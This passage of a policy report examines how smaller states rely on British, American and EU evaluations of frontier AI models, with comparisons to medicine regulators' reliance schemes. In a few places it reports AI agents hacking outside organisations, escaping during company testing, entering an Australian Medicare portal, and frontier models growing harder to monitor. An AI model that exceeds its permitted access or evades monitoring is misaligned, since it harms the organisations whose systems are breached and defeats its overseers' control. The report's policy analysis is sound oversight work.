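OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had "a recognized safety evaluation". If the government recognised evaluations from partner institutes, AISI's work could count towards an American purchasing decision. If it recognised only evaluations by CAISI and the assessors CAISI certifies, foreign developers would need an American review to sell to federal agencies, and other governments could respond with the same requirement.

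In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the proposals assume more agreement than exists. She points out that the voluntary commitments, the EU's Code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She also warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working test methods and enough staff, the United States would have neither the old rules nor a functioning replacement. CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent director make this a practical concern, including for any foreign government that had come to depend on its reviews.

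Khan's other main objection is to the deadline. Developers can launch if CAISI runs out of time, so the review is a real check only if CAISI can keep up with every release. She suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers.

Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. As Khan describes it, the government would test models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse a release if a model failed. Other countries could then defer to a formal decision, which today's institutes don't produce, and a smaller state could choose to ban or allow the same models. A state that did this would also be adopting an American judgement of acceptable risk, including whatever weight the US government gives to the success of American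 companies.

Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. None of these proposals had become law by the time CSIS finished its comparison.

### One reviewer for 27 countries

The EU's 27 members avoid separate reviews of general-purpose AI models by having one body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervise those models for all of them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

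When the EU's AI Office decides about a general-purpose model, the decision applies in Malta because Malta belongs to the EU. This differs from both recognition and reliance. When Malta relies on a British finding, it still makes its own decision, and it has no say in what AISI tests. Through the EU, Malta can do without its own team of testers and can use powers it could hardly exercise alone, since a developer could leave such a small market with little loss. In return, Malta gives up much of its freedom to set a different level of acceptable risk for these models.

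Member states keep some influence through the AI Board, where their representatives meet, and they also keep part of the supervisory work. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A diagnostic tool that a different company builds on the same model would normally fall to a national authority. That authority would have to rely on someone else's review of the tool's most important component, so pooling reduces the need for reliance within the EU but does not remove it.

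The office was growing as its new powers took effect. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people and could interview company staff during investigations. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power to demand anything. Not all of the 38 will be testers, so the EU may have to rely heavily on documents and outside experts, even though the law lets it do more.

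An open letter from several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament makes a similar complaint. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and whether its evaluation results are accurate. Without that ability, 27 governments would share one review that still relied on information the developer reported about itself.

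### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers. According to Mondaq, the office evaluates a model itself only if the company's information falls short, so it does not routinely test every new model.

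Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about attacks by the companies' agents on outside organisations before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission thus had early warning of at least some serious failures in American companies' tests, which few small states outside the EU could expect.

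The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

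In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Any government might ask these questions, but the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers.

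By early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The EU has the strongest legal powers of any body described so far, but in the first four months it had not publicly gone beyond asking questions in these two cases.

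Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act, which has exemptions for research, covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemptions by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the AI Office will have less power over the testing stage, when AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work.

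The other difficulty is political. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Soares reports that he threatened the bloc with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google. Apart from its effect on testing, pooling helps small members because they share the political consequences with 26 others, while a small state that fined OpenAI on its own would face the US government's reaction alone.

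The EU's powers also depend on a company wanting to do business there. The AI Office may have no authority over a model that nobody supplies in the EU, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch, and the Commission may have no more power to insist on access to it than AISI has. Attackers could still use such a model against European networks if they stole it.

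## Do smaller states rely on larger states' tests, and is this growing?

States outside the EU have no AI Office to act for them, so many would have to use another government's findings. Some do, but there are few clear public cases, and nearly all are warnings about cyberattacks. In the best-documented one, Australia's cyber agency based much of a public notice on a British test. No state is known to have allowed, restricted or bought a model because of a foreign test. Governments have signed more and more agreements on AI testing, but these agreements aren't evidence that they rely on each other's tests.

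### Why an agreement is not evidence of reliance

To show that a government relies on a foreign review, we need a decision by that government, or at least an official warning, and some sign that a foreign finding influenced it. An agreement to exchange methods provides neither. It may even reduce reliance, because once AISI has taught a Canadian team to build a good hacking test, the team can run the test itself and has less need of AISI's scores. An agreement to exchange results is stronger evidence, but the officials who receive the results may still base their decisions on something else.

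Australia and Canada, neither a leading tester, signed an agreement of this kind in early 2026. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), their cooperation "may include" exchanging information on "methodologies, tools and evaluations", joint research and staff exchanges. The two governments say they will name the responsible officials within 30 days and agree a work plan within 180. Each pays its own costs, either can leave with six months' notice, and the memorandum creates no legal obligations. It also does not authorise sharing classified or similarly protected information, which would exclude many findings about weapons or unrepaired software flaws. Both governments could fulfil the memorandum without ever using each other's results to advise a hospital or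 a bank.

### One British test abroad

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for studying how other countries use a test, because the model alarmed many governments, few of them could test it, and AISI published its findings. In the test, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and AISI published on 13 April, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How Mythos class AI is changing the cyber security risk*.

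In the six days between, other governments had little information beyond the developer's own claims. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a first notice on 9 April that repeated Anthropic's claim that the model had found software flaws that had survived decades of human review (ASD, 2026). Canada's central bank also acted without waiting for AISI, meeting the country's major lenders by 13 April to discuss Mythos, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, told reporters that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

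Australia's second notice, on 30 April, is the clearest example of reliance. ASD (2026) reported AISI's main conclusion, that Mythos was the first model to link single tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. ASD also reported the test's limits, such as the lack of active defenders, and noted that the model often got stuck in more complex networks, particularly between office computers and industrial equipment. AISI had observed that performance was still rising with more computing power, and ASD concluded from this that an attacker's strength would increasingly depend on how much computing power and time they had.

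ASD gave the foreign findings significant weight and then wrote its own advice, which fits the WHO's definition of reliance well. It also used Mozilla's report that Mythos found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser, and work by researchers who used cheap open models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws.

The British test had less effect on the advice. ASD wrote that events since 9 April "confirm the advice provided in our initial guidance", which it had issued before AISI published anything. It still advised organisations to install updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet and prepare for a break-in. But the test let ASD cite an independent tester instead of the company selling the model when it described the threat, and that gave Australian readers better reason to take the advice seriously.

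ASD went further than the test allows when it took the findings to reinforce the view that existing security controls, properly used, remain an effective obstacle to AI attacks. The simulation had no active defenders, so it can't show whether defenders would have stopped the model. The model's failures in more complex networks support ASD's conclusion better, though they may have been temporary. If ASD was thinking of the simulation that the newer Mythos Preview finished in May, its reassurance was out of date within weeks. A government that relies on a foreign test has to keep checking whether the tester has published a new one.

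The findings then reached Australian banks through the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority. In an April letter to the financial firms it supervises, APRA (2026) named Mythos and referred the firms to ASD's advice, but did not cite AISI. The letter also criticised company boards for relying too heavily on presentations from AI vendors. Governments had relied on vendors in a similar way until AISI published its findings.

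In a June speech, APRA cited AISI directly. It said British testing had confirmed that Mythos could link a series of minor vulnerabilities into a major breach, so flaws that a company would once have left until later now deserve more urgent attention. This is a more specific use of the test than ASD's, since it could change the order in which a bank repairs its software. But the speech did not mention that the test had no defenders or that seven attempts failed, so a bank director who heard only the speech would think the result more certain than AISI had presented it.

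### Canada, New Zealand and Singapore

The other three countries whose notices on Mythos are easiest to trace show much less evidence of reliance. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin for Canadian financial firms, lists AISI's evaluation among its related links, next to advice from Canada's own cyber agency and an industry group. The link shows that somebody at OSFI knew of the test and thought it worth reading, but not that the test influenced OSFI's advice.

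New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, relied on the developer's account of the model. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, its undated advisory, describes what "Anthropic says" the model can do and does not mention AISI. The advisory refers to "recent weeks" of commentary on models such as Mythos, which suggests that AISI had already published by then. Its recommendations, such as frequent updates, separated networks and close monitoring, closely resemble Australia's. Officials can write sound advice without consulting a test when the right precautions are the same at almost any level of threat.

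Singapore also acted quickly: its Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory in April and told the owners of critical infrastructure in early May to review their defences. Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats; boards told to own risks*, reports that the central bank also met the heads of major financial institutions. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) mentions AISI's findings as background, without attributing the mention to the Singaporean government. AISI's work may have influenced the officials who wrote the advisory and the order, but there is no firm evidence of this.

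The search found one notice that draws heavily on AISI's test, one supervisor's speech that cites it and one bulletin that links to it. Neither of the two central banks is known to have cited it. Those are few references for the most prominent government test of the year. The search also covered only four countries, all with close ties to Britain and able to read the findings in English, so other governments may well have used the test less.

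Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, described the foreign interest more warmly, telling reporters on 28 April that many other countries were "extremely interested in working with us", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said that such cooperation should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. Kendall had reason to present AISI as a success, and countries that want to learn from AISI may still want to run their own tests. Still, Britain signed agreements with three smaller states over the following seven months.

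### Canada: recognition of what?

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out what they agreed on standards, information and technical work.

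The governments say they will collaborate on "the development of interoperable standards" that would "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". "Recognition" here applies to security practices, not to reviews of the models themselves. If the governments agreed on a standard for protecting a model from theft, Canada might accept that a developer was secure because a British body had checked it against that standard. Canada would still have to decide for itself whether the model was too dangerous for a Canadian power company to use.

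Even that limited recognition is some way off, because someone has to write the standard, both countries have to adopt it, and someone has to check developers against it. For now, the governments have promised to work together on writing standards and to identify "priority areas for future cooperation".

The promise to share information could matter more for reliance. The governments "will enhance information-sharing arrangements", including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose intelligence agencies have long exchanged secrets. These channels could carry a finding that AISI would not publish, for example that an unreleased model had found a new way into a power grid's control systems. Canada could then warn its grid operators before the model came out.

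The Cabinet Office says that sensitive reports on AI security may be shared this way, but it doesn't say that AISI's test results will be. AISI might also need the developer's agreement to pass on what it had learned. A classified report is hard to use widely because most hospital or bank staff lack clearance to read it. Canadian officials would have to turn the finding into general advice, and the public might never learn where the advice came from.

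In the technical part, the governments commit to "establishing regular exchanges" on capabilities, risks and test methods. This is their firmest promise, since it will be easy to tell whether the exchanges take place. They commit only to "exploring" staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities", so they could discuss these, decide against them and still keep their word. A coordinated evaluation would be work sharing.

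Under the original partnership of May 2024, AISI would share its priority access to Britain's AI Research Resource with the new Canadian institute for their joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. Computing time helps a smaller institute run tests it otherwise couldn't. The renewal published in October does not mention shared access.

### Australia: reliance before the agreement

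Australia and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries "aim to" share information on AI capabilities, risks and good testing practice, conduct joint research and support the Network. Because this wording expresses only an intention, either country would have little cause to complain if the other shared less than expected.

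The British announcement is worded more firmly. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two institutes "will work together" and the partnership will "open the door to staff exchanges", which does not commit either side to an exchange. "Will work together" is a prediction in a press release, and Australia's more cautious verb is probably closer to what the parties signed. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*, describes an agreement to collaborate on evaluation practice and "share research findings". Those findings could include a test of a particular unreleased model, but neither government promises that they will.

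Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed, so most of the expertise was likely to flow from Britain to Australia at first. The new institute could also learn from AISI's mistakes. The aim was to build Australia's ability to test, which might later make it less dependent on AISI's results.

An agreement is a poor measure of how much one country relies on another's tests. ASD based its notice on AISI's Mythos test 25 days before the two countries signed their memorandum. It could do so because AISI had put the findings on its website. An agreement would matter more for results that AISI did not publish, but it is much harder to find out whether Australia has received any.

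### Norway: a commitment to explore

Britain's agreement with Norway is the most cautious of the three. The ministers signed it in Oslo on 12 November 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* gives the full text. They "committed to explore collaboration" in six "potential areas", including AI security, computing infrastructure, defence and research policy. The two governments could meet this commitment by considering each area, even if no joint work followed.

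For AI security, the ministers would explore closer cooperation between AISI and AI Norway. The two would share good practice in testing and exchange "knowledge of the capabilities and risks" of advanced systems, which could mean anything from a confidential test report to a general briefing. The statement names the British and Norwegian cyber security agencies as a channel for the cyber work. This is useful for Norway, which is outside both the Network and the Five Eyes, because cyber agencies are used to handling sensitive warnings.

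The ministers also state that their text creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law, and that cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. AISI could therefore withhold its test results on a dangerous model from Norway without breaking the agreement, and Norway could ignore any results it received.

### The record of ten states

The table shows what ten smaller or less well-equipped states have done. The first column of evidence covers published tests, and the last covers warnings or decisions that used a foreign government's test. "Unknown" means there is no firm evidence either way, and the state may well have tests, agreements or warnings of its own.

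| State | Published tests of AI models | Agreement with Britain | Public use of a foreign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint exercises, 2025 | Memorandum, 25 May 2026 | ASD notice, 30 April 2026; APRA speech, June 2026 |
| Canada | Joint exercises, 2025 | Partnership, May 2024; renewed 13 October 2026 | OSFI bulletin, undated, links to AISI's Mythos test |
| Singapore | Joint exercises, 2024 and 2025, parts of which it led | Unknown | Warnings in April and May 2026, with no confirmed use of AISI's test |
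| New Zealand | Unknown | Unknown | Undated advisory on Mythos cites Anthropic, not AISI |
| Norway | Unknown | Statement of intent, 12 November 2026 | Unknown |
| Japan | Joint exercises, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Joint exercises, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kenya | Joint exercises, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Switzerland | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

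All the tests in the table are the Network's joint exercises. They show that a state has some people who can run or grade a test. AISI's Mythos report gave its readers advance warning about a new frontier model, but none of the joint exercises gave a government such a warning.

The column on foreign tests is almost empty outside Australia and Canada, partly because governments publish in different languages and partly because cyber agencies seldom explain where their advice comes from. The gaps are therefore not evidence that Japan relies on nobody, or that it secretly relies on AISI.

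### Specialists and receivers

Singapore has the clearest speciality of the ten, having led much of the Network's work on languages and agents. A British ministry that wanted to know how a model behaves in Malay would have good reason to use Singapore's results. A large tester can therefore rely on a small one that has knowledge it lacks.

Skill in language testing gives a state influence over how others test, but developers decide who gets access to their most dangerous models. In early May, Tan Kiat How, speaking for Singapore's government, said that it had no direct access to Mythos, according to The Online Citizen. Although Singapore is one of the Network's most active members, it had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to publish about the model that most worried its banks, much as New Zealand did.

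Canada and Norway offer Britain other things in return for its testing expertise. The Cabinet Office says the Canadian partnership combines Canada's research strengths with Britain's testing experience. With Norway, the ministers mention clean energy and secure digital infrastructure, and propose to explore the hosting of national computing facilities. A small state may find it cheaper to offer electricity and data centres in return for testing expertise than to build a testing team that AISI would treat as an equal.

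New Zealand seems to rely more on others' assessments, at least in its public advice on Mythos. That is reasonable for a small country that mainly needs to tell organisations to update their software. The weakness is that it took its description of the threat from the model's developer, when an independent test was probably available for free.

### What pushes a state to want its own capacity

Canada's national cyber agency gained access to Mythos on 2 June 2026, as Reevely and Osman (2026) report in *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*. Canada therefore did not rely only on Britain for its knowledge of the model. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* says Anthropic was expanding the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. The agency could now look for flaws in the software that Canadian institutions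 use, which AISI's test had not covered. In a June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said it would assess emerging capabilities that could strengthen the country's defences.

Ten days after Canada got access, the American export ban cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newer models. In its June speech, APRA told Australian banks to learn from this. It called frontier AI a "sovereign access risk", because a bank that depends on one foreign model could lose it through "a regulatory decision made overseas". APRA wanted boards to ask who controls access to each model they use and what they would do if they lost it.

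APRA was talking about banks that use AI, but a government that relies on foreign tests faces a similar risk. A single American order can take a model away from both an Australian bank and the British institute that Australia expects to test it. To spread knowledge within Australia, APRA expected firms with early access to share what they learned with others, and it had begun holding roundtables with ASD and another financial regulator. These give Australia some evidence of its own, although banks examine models for different purposes than a safety institute does and may be slow to share embarrassing results.

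Foreign tests can't establish what a model did in an incident at home. When an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, Australia could not have learned what the agent had read or changed from a British score for the model's hacking ability. To find that out, a government needs people who can go through the portal's logs. Ideally they would also replay the agent's run, as Anthropic did after AISI's July incident.

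Local capacity helps more with investigating an incident like the Medicare one than with testing an unreleased model. Australia can examine its own servers without asking a developer, although it would need OpenAI's help to see the agent's instructions and reasoning. Even a well-staffed Australian institute would need American consent to test the next model before release. Australia was setting up its institute in May 2026, and it is unclear how much the Medicare incident affected its plans.

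Smaller states are also cooperating with one another. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) followed a meeting between the two countries' ministers in India on 19 February. In November both countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with Bahrain, Finland, France and the Netherlands, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed and promised to allow some independent testing and give early warnings.

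That promise could give the six governments that signed a way to learn about new models without going through AISI, since Britain is not among them. But the companies promised only "some" testing, which leaves them much choice over which models they offer and to whom. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

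### Is reliance growing?

Bilateral agreements have become more common. Of those described here, one dates from 2024 and five from 2026: Canada's with Norway, Australia's with Canada, and Britain's with Australia, Canada and Norway. Political meetings have also become more frequent. The Cabinet Office records that Solomon gathered like-minded ministers on 18 September, and that three days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a call for control of frontier models at the UN.

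There is much less evidence that this reliance is growing. The dated cases, ASD's notice and APRA's speech, both fall between the end of April and June 2026 and concern Mythos Preview. No government test before April had caused so much public alarm, so the two cases are a real change from earlier years. But they could equally be a response to one unusual model. Proving a trend would require warnings or purchasing decisions that cite later tests of other models, and preferably a case in which the foreign result changed what the government did.

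The supply of tests has also become less certain. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI did not get to test the model before its release in September. Australia therefore could not repeat what it had done in April, and CAISI was not publishing safety reports that could have filled the gap. More agreements with Britain will not increase reliance on its tests if AISI has less to share.

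Secrecy makes all these judgements uncertain. On 29 April OSFI emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of Canadian banks and insurers a warning that named Mythos. The email became public only because Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. Until then, outsiders could have known only of OSFI's bulletin and public comments. Other supervisors may have sent similar letters, with or without relying on foreign evidence. APRA says it has spoken directly to several foreign regulators about frontier AI, and such conversations rarely leave a public record.

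Joint warnings are also hard to interpret. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes called on organisations to act against AI-enabled threats, and APRA quoted their statement to Australian banks. All five agencies signed it, but some probably contributed much more of the evidence than others. New Zealand may have relied on British or American findings, even though its own advisory cited only Anthropic.

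These hidden cases probably aren't spread evenly across the ten states. Australia, Canada and New Zealand can receive secret findings through the Five Eyes, so the public record probably understates their reliance the most. Singapore, Kenya and Switzerland have no such channel and would need separate arrangements to get the same material. If most of the growth in reliance is happening in secret, it is mainly helping states that were already close to the two largest testers.

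## What have medicines, aircraft and IT security shown about when regulators defer?

When Australia's cyber agency used a British test to warn about Mythos, it had no agreed rules on which foreign findings to trust or how far. Drug regulators, aviation authorities and the bodies that certify secure IT products have had such rules for decades. They defer to each other often, but mostly when they can see the evidence behind the first review, have some way to check the reviewer and can still refuse the product. Few of these conditions are yet in place for reviews of frontier models.

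### Reviewing a cancer drug together

To sell a new medicine in several countries, a company must send each regulator a dossier of evidence on how it makes the medicine and the results of laboratory studies and clinical trials. It usually applies first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients elsewhere may wait years, often because the company applies late to their regulator.

The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 to shorten that wait for cancer drugs. Its reviewers can propose a drug with impressive results that meets an unmet need, and companies can also ask to take part. For each foreign regulator, the company signs a letter that allows the FDA to share its data, and then applies to that regulator. The regulators work from a shared FDA template and the FDA can coordinate their questions to the company, but each partner reviews the drug and decides for itself, according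 to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. The FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partners: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland.

How much the partners contribute depends on when they receive the application. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), a review written partly by staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, describes three types of submission. In Type A, the company applies to the FDA and the partner at about the same time. In Type B, the partner receives the application more than 30 days later but still joins the FDA's review meetings. In Type C, the partner typically receives it after the FDA has approved the drug, and gets information without joining the meetings. Type C is the most common,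 so much of Orbis is closer to relying on a finished American review than to sharing the work. The FDA says many regulators choose to wait because they lack the staff to keep up with a joint review.

By early September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 applications through Orbis, and at least one partner had approved 88 of them. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. Most of the applications were for new uses of existing drugs.

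*Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) measured how often the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, reached the same decision as the FDA on cancer drugs. The two agreed on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%) and 31 of 41 other applications (76%). Zosso-Pavic and colleagues treat this as an increase in agreement, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time. Overall, the regulators disagreed on 15 of 67 applications (22%). The rate was about 16% for new substances and 26% for new uses of existing drugs. Both regulators are experienced and had much the same kind of evidence, so this level of disagreement is a good reason for each to keep its own decision.

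Orbis had a clearer effect on speed. Companies applied to Swissmedic a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA for Orbis drugs, compared with 168 days for other cancer drugs. Swissmedic's own review took 236 days for Orbis drugs and 314 days for the others. Joint work may not explain all of the difference, because the FDA picks promising drugs for Orbis and regulators may review those faster anyway.

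Orbis also depends on companies choosing to apply abroad. A conference abstract, *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, reports a noticeable decline in the project between 2020 and 2025. It links the decline to "most-favored-nation" pricing, under which the United States would tie its drug prices to the lower ones paid in other rich countries. That would give companies a reason to delay selling in countries where prices are lower. The timing doesn't prove that the policy caused the decline. Still, the situation resembles AISI's in September 2026, when American policy probably affected which foreign reviewers saw a product.

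### Dividing one dossier

The Access Consortium is a group of medium-sized regulators from Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, and does not include the FDA. A company sends each participating regulator the same dossier, except for a section on national requirements. Each regulator reviews its own national section, but usually only one reviews each of the three large scientific parts (manufacturing quality, laboratory studies and clinical trials). The others check that regulator's report, and the group agrees on a single list of questions for the company. Each regulator then approves or rejects the medicine for its own country.

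The Access regulators had approved 60 new substances through shared reviews by the end of 2023. Skerritt and colleagues report that these reviews were faster than ordinary ones by 5 days in Canada, 27 in Australia, 86 in Singapore and 102 in Switzerland. The larger gain was that companies applied to the Access regulators sooner, 68 to 93 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. A single shared process gives companies more reason to apply early in four or five medium-sized markets.

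Dividing a dossier requires a lot of prior agreement. Some members ask for much more detail on manufacturing than others, which leads companies to leave those members out or avoid Access altogether. The members also judged the process too slow for COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, so during the pandemic they exchanged information but did not divide the reviews.

### Using a review that somebody else has finished

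Switzerland also has a reliance procedure, under Article 13 of its Therapeutic Products Act. If a country with comparable standards has already approved a medicine, the company can submit that country's assessment with its Swiss application. Swissmedic takes the assessment into account and concentrates on the questions it still has to decide for Switzerland. In 2025 the median time for a new substance was 307 days under this procedure, compared with 480 days under the standard one, according to Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), a study it produced with the Swiss drug industry.

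The table shows why the faster review did not bring medicines to Swiss patients sooner. All figures are medians in days for new substances that Swissmedic approved in 2025.

| Procedure | Swiss review | Company applied after EU | Approved after EU | Approved after US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 (reliance) | 307 | 610 | 511 | 601 |
| Access (work sharing) | 395 | 66 | 17 | 128 |
| All procedures | 392 | 362 | 212 | 485 |

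Medicines reviewed under Article 13 had a review 88 days shorter than those in Access, but were approved about a year and four months later relative to the EU. A regulator can't rely on a review until somebody has finished it, and companies then waited longer still. The samples are small. Access had 8 cases, while Article 13 had 13 for review time and 9 for the comparison with the EU. Companies may also use Article 13 for medicines they were in no hurry to sell in Switzerland. Still, the difference in approval timing is large enough to give a regulator that needs an early answer good reason to prefer sharing the work.

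Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) began running its International Recognition Procedure on 1 January 2024. A medicine must already have approval from a listed regulator in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, or the EU and its neighbours. Despite its name, the procedure is closer to reliance than recognition, since the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* provides for a "targeted assessment" and a right to reject weak applications.

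The company first fills in a form that determines its route. Route A takes 60 days and is for medicines with a foreign approval less than two years old and the same manufacturing process. Route B takes 110 days and is for applications with any of about two dozen complications, such as a first-in-class substance, a clinical trial without a comparison group, newer data than the foreign regulator saw, or a foreign assessment that followed guidelines Britain has not adopted. In Route B, the company can stop the clock for up to 60 days while it answers questions. If serious objections remain at the end, MHRA takes advice from an expert commission and returns to its national timetable of 210 days.

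Two of the rules concern the quality of the foreign review. The MHRA refuses to rely on a review that itself relied on another regulator's, and it requires the company to supply every version of the foreign assessment reports. These must be in English and, under supplementary MHRA guidance, unredacted except for personal information. The company must also disclose whether any other listed regulator has refused the medicine, and report at once if the original regulator reaches a negative view of it.

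Median times in September 2026 were 60 days for Route A and 109 for Route B (MHRA, 2026). Companies wait longer. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* (Wang, Zhang and Uddin) used records of 456 decisions up to 1 May 2025 and found that new substances on Route B took 184 days on average. The 60-day pause and the 14 days allowed for initial checks would account for the whole difference between the two Route B figures. Of the 14 new substances on that route, 11 used an EU review, and all 11 reached the EU market first. The other three used American or Canadian reviews and reached Britain before the EU.

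Relying on another regulator's review isn't always faster than doing a full review. MHRA's ordinary review of new substances took a median of 86 days in September 2026, which was faster than Route B. That figure covers one month and perhaps few applications, but a well-staffed regulator may save little time by using another regulator's report.

### What makes a small drug regulator rely on others

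In the best available interviews, lack of expertise is a stronger motive for deferring to another regulator than lack of money. Adams, Cuff and Liberti (2023), in *A Mixed Methods Study to Explore Relevant Metrics for a Results Framework*, surveyed 70 people, mostly from industry, and interviewed ten, half of them from regulators. Survey respondents ranked access to expertise the regulator lacks second among 11 possible measures of success, and savings for the regulator last. Interviewees said that poorly resourced regulators rely on others largely because they can't predict which specialists the next complicated product will need. Relying on another regulator also lets them use its experts without publicizing that they have none. A ministry with no one who can test an AI model has much the same problem.

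A regulator's resources affect whether it defers. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that 13 of 20 Latin American and Caribbean regulators rely on others' decisions, mostly because they lack the means to fully appraise new medicines. Some very small states go as far as recognition. Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia recognise South Africa's decisions and Zanzibar recognises Tanzania's, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*. Among medium and large regulators, Skerritt and colleagues found recognition only in Mexico and, more recently, Britain and New Zealand. New Zealand's proposed procedure requires approvals from two foreign regulators.

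The obstacles are often legal or practical. *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 drug companies about using European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews in 70 countries. Two thirds of the companies complained of extra local paperwork, and 54% of problems with unredacted reports. 44% said that regulators interpreted "sameness" of product too strictly, and 41% said that some countries had no legal framework for reliance. These complaints come from companies that would like less scrutiny, but regulators report some of the same problems. A 2026 pilot invited regulators to rely on an EMA review of a new use for a cancer drug. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* reports that some declined because they had no legal route, too few staff, or a faster local procedure.

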